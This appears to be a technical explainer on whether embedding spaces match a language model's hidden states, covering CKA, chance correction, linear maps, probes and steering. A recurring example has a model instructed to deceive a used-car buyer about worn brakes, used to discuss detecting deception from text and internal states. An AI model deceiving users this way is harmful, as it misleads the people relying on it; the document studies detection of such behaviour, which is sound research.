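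*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found this dependence on the number of examples in real data. Huh and colleagues had measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Koepke and colleagues repeated this with one image model and one language model and got an overlap of 0.135, which fell to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million examples. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may be the only other car, in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the two models' arrangements do match at the level of broad categories.

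Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between two models of the same kind of data stayed stable in larger collections. This is encouraging for comparisons between text models, but an analyst should still test the distinctions that matter to her. One model might place a hedged answer about diabetes near plain answers about diabetes, while another might place it near hedged answers about heart disease.

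Chance can also raise the scores. Two unrelated spaces, each with d independent coordinates of equal variance, have an expected CKA of about d / (n + d) on n texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 texts, that is 0.67. Real spaces have most of their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the figure. If 100 equal directions held all the variance, it would be about 0.05. Gorbett and Jana evaluated their language models on 2,000 texts with the formula above, which doesn't correct for chance. We therefore can't tell how far a score just above 0.5 exceeds the score of unrelated models. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k / (n − 1) regardless of the number of coordinates, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

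Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the texts in one space, so that each embedding has the wrong partner, and calculating the score again. They repeat this 200 times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.43. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which adds a second bias. Two networks with 36 layers each have 1,296 pairs of layers, and the highest of so many scores will be high even by chance. The correction therefore has to repeat the search for the highest score after each shuffle.

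The team applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45, weakening what had seemed to be confirmation that better models converge. The corrected CKA scores also no longer rose consistently with model size. The correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which examples are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues interpret this differently, arguing that ten neighbours out of 1,024 examples still reflect only broad categories.

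An analyst can make this test stricter by shuffling only within topics. The shuffled versions then keep the agreement about topic, so a score above the threshold means that the two spaces share structure finer than topic.

### From embedding models to a generating model

There is good evidence that embedding models resemble one another, at least for texts like those used to fit the translation. This doesn't show that an embedding model resembles the generating model, even if both resemble the same reader model, because two models can each have a high CKA with a third and still not resemble each other. For example, if an embedding model gives equal weight to topic and tone, the reader model represents only topic, and the generating model represents only tone, then the embedding model has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the other two, while their CKA with each other is zero. Real models are unlikely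 to differ so cleanly, but scores of about 0.7 do not rule it out.

As Gorbett and Jana describe it, Roeder and colleagues proved in 2020 that a broad class of networks, including language models, learn representations that differ only by a linear map when they share the same architecture, objective and training data. An embedding model and a generating model rarely meet all three conditions, so the theorem usually can't establish that they arrange texts alike.

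An answer has one embedding but many hidden states, so to compare them directly the analyst has to choose a layer and a way to combine the hidden states across tokens. Different choices can give different scores, and if she tries several, she has to correct for having done so.

Common ancestry can also inflate the agreement found in a direct comparison. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Qwen3-8B come from the same model family, and the results for E5, GTE and Stella show how much of an ancestor's geometry can survive contrastive training. Even if the two Qwen models agreed closely, the result might not apply to answers from Claude or GPT. The analyst could check this by repeating the comparison with an embedding model from another family, such as EmbeddingGemma. If the agreement fell sharply, shared ancestry would be the likely reason.

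## Testing whether the embedding space matches the model that wrote the text

An embedding model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish two internal states that lead to the same words. Suppose a language model answers questions from people buying used cars. In one conversation, the inspection record in its prompt lists no faults, and it writes, "The brakes are in good condition." In another, the record lists worn brakes, the prompt includes an instruction to deceive the buyer, and the model writes the same sentence. Any embedding model gives the two sentences the same embedding, even though the language model's hidden states differ because attention draws on a different prompt in each case.

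### The limit set by the text

Let S be the condition under which the model wrote (sincere or deceptive), T the text and E its embedding. S can affect E only through T, so the three form a chain, S → T → E. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(S; E) ≤ I(S; T)

Here, I denotes mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. No computation on the text can add information about S that isn't already in the text. This limit also applies to a reader model's hidden states, and even to those of the generating model if the analyst runs it on the answer without the original prompt.

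A difference too small to detect reliably from one answer can be detected from many. Suppose the model writes "rest assured" in 20% of its sincere answers and 30% of its deceptive ones, and the answers are otherwise alike. If both conditions are equally common, identifying the condition takes 1 bit of information, and one answer provides about 0.01 bits. The best possible guess from one answer is right 55% of the time. But with 293 answers from each condition, the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

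This works only if the condition affects the text. For n answers that are independent once S is fixed,

I(S; T₁, …, Tₙ) ≤ I(S; T₁) + … + I(S; Tₙ)

If every term on the right is zero, answers to the same prompt are uninformative, however many are collected. Other prompts may still help, because the two conditions could produce identical answers about the brakes but different answers to "What would you check before buying this car?"

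Embeddings can also differ more than the internal states do. When a model answers the same prompt twice, both answers start from the same hidden states, but random sampling of the first few tokens can make them diverge. A large distance between their embeddings therefore does not prove that the model was in different states when it began the two answers.

### What contrastive training does to a language model

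Many embedding models start out as language models, but their embeddings may not stay close to the original hidden states. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM2VEC-GEN* that contrastive training, by pulling questions towards matching documents, creates a new space that no longer matches the one in which the language model represents its own responses.

Their alternative leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model first writes a response to each of 160,000 questions, and a separate embedding model, the teacher, embeds the responses. The team then adds ten new tokens after each question. Two small networks convert the final hidden states of these tokens into vectors, and the average of the vectors is the embedding. Training changes only the new tokens and the small networks, to reduce the loss

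L = |e − ê|² − Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | p₁, …, p₁₀, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here e is the teacher's embedding of the response, ê is the new embedding, rⱼ is the response's j-th token, and the ps are vectors computed from the ten new tokens. The first term brings ê close to e. The second is small when the unchanged language model can reproduce its response from the ten vectors. After training, a user can obtain an embedding of the model's likely response without generating the response.

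These are the results for Qwen3-8B, compared with its teacher, a version of the same model converted with LLM2Vec without labelled data:

| Test | Teacher | LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| MTEB average (English) | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Success in finding harmful passages for harmful requests (lower is safer) | 54.2 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval that requires reasoning | 14.9 | 20.2 |

Harmful requests retrieve fewer harmful passages because the embedding represents the model's refusal. BehnamGhader and colleagues applied the language model's output layer to the new tokens after a request for a tutorial on fraud, and the highest-scoring words included "illegal" and "laws". A version of LLM2Vec with ordinary contrastive training on labelled pairs averaged 65.7 on MTEB, higher than both models in the table.

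The second term of the loss mattered for interpretation but had little effect on benchmark scores. In a test with Qwen3-4B, removing it lowered the average on ten tasks only from 67.9 to 67.5, but the share of embeddings that the language model could turn back into a valid response to the question fell from over 80% to 1% or less. A high benchmark score is therefore no evidence that the original language model can still use an embedding.

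LLM2Vec-Gen does not give direct access to the model's own space either. Its small networks are trained to imitate a teacher model that was itself trained with a mild contrastive method, the version of SimCSE that pairs each sentence with itself. It also embeds the response the model is likely to give, whereas an analyst usually has answers the model has already written.

An embedding model keeps some link to the original language model after ordinary contrastive training. *Text2Token* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Nie and colleagues, who passed embeddings from contrastively trained models through the original model's output layer. This layer had not been trained along with the embeddings, but the most probable tokens were still key words of the text. For a description of a 14-stringed instrument covered in goatskin, they included "instrument", "string" and, from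 one model, "drum", which the description doesn't mention. These words concern the text's subject, so the result is weaker evidence about tone or style of reasoning.

### Which internal vectors to compare

Studies from 2026 show that the way an analyst reduces an answer's hidden states to one vector strongly affects how well they match another space.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia. They compared the model's final-layer hidden states with the image model DINOv2's vectors for the pictures, using a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that corrects for chance. Averaging the hidden states over 128 generated tokens gave a score of 0.410, higher than any single token's. Averaging them over the prompt's tokens gave 0.184, although the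 prompt contained the caption.

Averaging can raise a score just by reducing noise, so the team compared the averages with versions that had random noise added. The original averages scored higher when each caption was compared with its own picture, but not when the team shuffled the pictures. Different parts of an answer therefore seem to contribute different information about the scene. Because the experiment used an image model as the reference, it doesn't show whether averages also preserve tone or honesty.

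The same study gives a reason for caution about reader models. As Qwen3 wrote, the match between its hidden states and the pictures changed in recognisable phases, from a general preamble through recalling facts to describing the scene. These phases disappeared when another language model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed Qwen3's text, although OLMo3's hidden states matched the pictures better for that text than for its own. A reader model can therefore represent the content of a text well without reproducing the changes that took place in the writing model. In the opposite test, Qwen3's match first improved and then worsened as it processed text by OLMo3, which sometimes got facts wrong, such as placing Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario.

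Hidden states are not the only candidates. In the attention step, each token sends the others a value vector, v = W_V x̃, where x̃ is the token's normalised hidden state and W_V is a learned matrix. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, tested several internal vectors as text embeddings, without further training, on 14 MTEB tasks:

| Internal vector | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
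|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Attention values, averaged over tokens and selected layers | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Attention output for the last token, with a prompt to forecast what follows | 55.0 | 56.8 |

The method in the last row needed the prompt. A similar method that weighted the values by the last token's attention scored about 32 to 33 without a prompt. The best layers varied by model and task, so averaging several good layers was safer than choosing one.

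Value vectors do not contain anything that the hidden states lack. Multiplying by W_V and averaging can take place in either order:

average of W_V x̃ₜ = W_V × (average of x̃ₜ)

At each layer, the averaged values are therefore a linear function of the averaged normalised hidden states. The values' higher scores must come from how W_V stretches the space, which gives directions that help with these tasks more weight in the cosine. The choice between values and hidden states matters when an analyst compares cosines or CKA scores, but it should matter much less if she fits a linear map, since the map can learn the weights.

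### Fitting a map from hidden states to embeddings

Suppose the analyst has the weights of Qwen3-8B, along with 10,000 prompts and the model's answers. She can test how well an outside embedding space matches the model in six steps:

1. Run the model over each prompt and answer, and save the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at several layers. Embed the answers with a model from another family, such as EmbeddingGemma.
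2. Split the data by prompt, with 8,000 prompts for fitting and 2,000 for testing.
3. Fit a linear map from hidden states to embeddings.
4. Measure how well the map predicts each direction of interest on the test prompts, and compare the result with shuffled pairs.
5. Carry the embedding direction into the hidden states and compare it with a probe trained there.
6. Steer the model by changing its hidden states, and measure the effect on its answers.

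If each prompt has several answers, all the answers to a given prompt should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the map could score well on the test answers by learning what answers to those prompts are usually like. The analyst should also choose the layer using only the first 8,000 prompts.

If hᵢ is the hidden-state vector for answer i and eᵢ is its embedding, the map is the matrix W and the vector c that minimise

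Σᵢ |eᵢ − (Whᵢ + c)|² + λ‖W‖²

The last term, a ridge penalty, discourages large entries in W. It is needed because Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so each coordinate of the embedding requires fitting 4,096 weights to 8,000 answers.

For a direction u in the embedding space, such as hedging, the fit on the test prompts is

R²(u) = 1 − Σᵢ (u · eᵢ − u · êᵢ)² / Σᵢ (u · eᵢ − u · ē)²

Here êᵢ is the predicted embedding and ē is the average embedding. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. A high overall R² can hide a failure, as a high CKA score can. If topic has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, while hedging has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0, the overall R² is still 90/101 ≈ 0.89.

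To measure how well the map would perform by chance, the analyst pairs each hidden-state vector with the embedding of a different answer, then fits and tests the map again. Shuffling only within topics makes the test stricter, as it does in comparisons between whole spaces. The analyst should also check how well token count alone predicts u · e.

Even a result far above these baselines may arise only because the hidden states and the embedding come from the same words. Both may record, for example, that an answer contains "perhaps" and "might". The analyst can test this by running an unrelated language model over the same answers and fitting a second map from its hidden states. If the second map does equally well, the match is not specific to the model that wrote the text.

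Another approach is to use hidden states from before the text exists. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, took hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the break between two paragraphs. They fitted a linear map to the next paragraph's embedding in SONAR, a separate space whose embeddings a decoder can turn back into text. They then compared the decoded text with the real paragraph, using the cosine similarity given by another embedding model:

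| Text compared with the real next paragraph | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Written by the model with no context | 0.20 |
| Written with only the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Decoded from the linear map | 0.55 |
| Written by the model with the full earlier text | 0.82 |
| The real paragraph, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

The hidden states at the break therefore contain information about a paragraph that the model has not yet written. Some of this information may be only the topic of the earlier text, which the baseline without context lacked. A language model judged that 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with supporting facts. When the team instead put the saved hidden states into a copy of Llama and let it continue writing, 15% shared such details. The map and the decoder therefore lost some detail that the hidden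 states contained.

The fifth step follows from the map's equation. The predicted score of an answer along u is

u · (Wh + c) = (Wᵀu) · h + u · c

The term u · c is the same for every answer, so Wᵀu is the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to u in the embeddings. Suppose the hidden states have three coordinates, the embeddings have two, and W has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). The direction u = (0.6, 0.8) becomes Wᵀu = (0.6, 0.8, 0.4). For h = (1, 2, 1), the product Wh is (3, 1). The dot product of u with Wh is 2.6, and so is the dot product of Wᵀu with h.

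The analyst then trains an ordinary probe for hedging on labelled hidden states from the 8,000 prompts and compares its AUROC on the test prompts with that of the carried direction, Wᵀu. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so if the probe reaches 0.90 and the carried direction reaches 0.82, the carried direction keeps 0.32/0.40 = 80% of the probe's performance above chance. Comparing AUROCs is more informative than calculating the cosine between the two directions, because when the hidden-state coordinates are correlated, two directions with a low cosine can still rank the answers in almost the same order.

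If the probe detects hedging but the carried direction doesn't, the hidden states contain information about hedging that the embedding direction doesn't capture. If neither detects it, hedging may be absent from the chosen layers, or the hidden states may represent it in a way a linear probe can't detect.

Hidden states from the used-car conversations differ partly because one prompt contains an instruction to deceive, so a probe could detect the instruction instead of the deception. The analyst should also test the probe on differently worded instructions, and on prompts that mention deception but ask for an honest answer.

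### Reading a property and changing it

A direction from which we can read a property is not necessarily one that changes the property when we add it to the hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a range of directions given by

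w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives a direction adjusted to separate the groups well, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with matched texts for reading and steering.

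The earlier example of two correlated coordinates shows why the directions differ. Hedged and plain answers differed on average by (1, 0), but the best direction for separating them was (1, −0.8), because the second coordinate helped cancel noise in the first. Adding (1, −0.8) to a hidden state also lowers the second coordinate, even though its average is the same for hedged and plain answers. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that multiplying such a reading direction by the covariance of the data gives the pattern it detects. Here the within-group covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so the product is (0.36, 0), which points along the difference of means.

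A property can also be readable from a hidden state without affecting later text. For example, the state may encode that the last sentence was hedged even if no later computation uses that information. Conversely, changing a quantity that is nearly constant across all the answers might have a large effect on later text, even though that quantity would be useless for telling the answers apart.

For steering, the analyst should therefore replace Wᵀu with Vδ. Here V comes from a second map fitted in the opposite direction, h ≈ Ve + d, and δ is the average difference between the embeddings of hedged and plain answers. The constant d cancels because δ is a difference. Wᵀu and Vδ would point the same way if u lay along δ and the map were a pure rotation, but a fitted map rarely is. Sadeghi and Becker used these two rules to carry directions between language models. Carried probes kept 81% to 91%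 of their performance above chance. The difference of means lost more of its effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though only three were clear enough to classify under criteria fixed in advance. If the same holds between embedding models and language models, it would be easier to find a match between them for detecting hedging than for changing it.

To steer the model, she adds a multiple of the unit vector w along Vδ while it writes:

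h′ = h + a|h|w

A larger strength a disturbs everything the model writes, so a direction could appear effective only because the push was stronger. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by comparing all directions at the same level of side effect, which they measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences with and without the push.

Steering with random directions, scaled to have the same side effect as w, shows how much hedging an arbitrary change to the hidden states produces. If w were no better than a random direction, it would increase hedging more than all of 99 random directions only about once in 100 times. Most random directions lie outside the part of the space where hidden states usually vary, so the analyst should also try differences of means computed after shuffling the hedged and plain labels. She should have people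 or a language model rate the hedging in the steered answers rather than score it with the embedding direction, because that direction's validity is what she is testing.

An average across questions can also hide differences in how much steering changes a model's answers. In an experiment on factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown". The models then declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had given varying wrong answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer. A steering test on one kind of prompt may therefore overstate or understate the effect on others.

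Successful steering shows that shifting hidden states along w can change the output, but not that the model relies on w when it hedges without steering. To test this, the analyst can remove each hidden state's component along w and check whether the model hedges less in its ordinary answers. If it hedges just as much, the result is hard to interpret, because the model might represent hedging in several places.

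### What each level of access permits

Each result supports a different claim, and most of them require the generating model's weights:

| Access | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Two versions' answers differ on new prompts | The versions behave differently on prompts of this kind |
| Weights | The map predicts an embedding direction better than shuffled pairs do | The hidden states contain linear information about that property of the text |
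| Weights | The map also does better than one from an unrelated language model | Part of the match is specific to the generating model |
| Weights | Wᵀu does nearly as well as a probe trained on hidden states | The embedding direction matches the model's own information about the property |
| Weights | Steering along Vδ has more effect than random directions | Changing this direction can change the property |
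| Weights | Removing the direction reduces the property in ordinary answers | The model relies on this direction when it writes such answers |

If two versions of a model use the same prompts and sampling settings but produce texts with different frequencies, their next-token probabilities must differ somewhere, which implies some internal difference. But the text alone isn't enough to identify which layer or direction is responsible.

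An analyst without access to a model's weights can still control the conditions under which it writes. She can ask for sincere and deceptive answers to the same questions, train a classifier on their embeddings, and test it on new topics. If the classifier does no better than chance, she should try one that works on the text itself, since the embedding may have lost the relevant information. If that also fails, either the answers don't differ or the classifier missed the difference. If either classifier succeeds, the result applies to instructed deception, which might leave different traces from deception that nobody asked for.

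She can also carry out the full test on several open models. If a hedging direction from the embedding space matches the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, she can reasonably guess that it matches those of a closed model she hasn't examined. The closed model's developer could check this guess without releasing the weights. The analyst would supply the prompts, the embedding direction and the analysis code in advance, and the developer would run the test and report the fit on test prompts, the probe comparison and the steering results.
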